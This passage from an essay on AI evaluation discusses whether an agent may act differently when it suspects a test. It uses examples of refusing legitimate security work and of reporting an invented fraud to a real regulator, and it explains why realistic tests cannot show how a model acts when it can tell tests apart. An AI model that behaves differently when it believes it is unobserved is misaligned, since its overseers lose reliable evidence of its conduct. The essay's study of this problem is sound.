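A further objection is that some acts are right in a test and wrong elsewhere. In an authorized security exercise, an agent may have to attack a practice system. If it treated every practice system as a stranger's computer, it would refuse legitimate work, and nobody could measure its abilities. Treating everything as real could also cause harm, since an agent that found evidence of a fraud invented for a test might report it to an actual regulator.

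These cases suggest that the rule should be narrower. An agent can take clear permission into account, but it shouldn't treat its own guess that a setting is fake as permission to do something that would be seriously harmful if the setting were real. In the security exercise, it could attack the systems listed in its instructions and stop if it came across any other, without having to decide whether that system was simulated.

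Checking whether an AI follows even this narrower rule is difficult because every check is another test. Developers can make tests more realistic or observe the AI in ordinary work. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic did both, using internal trials and test environments that it believed the model couldn't distinguish from real use. Good behavior in these settings is better evidence of how the model will act when released. But if the model can't tell these tests from real use, they can't show how it would act if it could tell.
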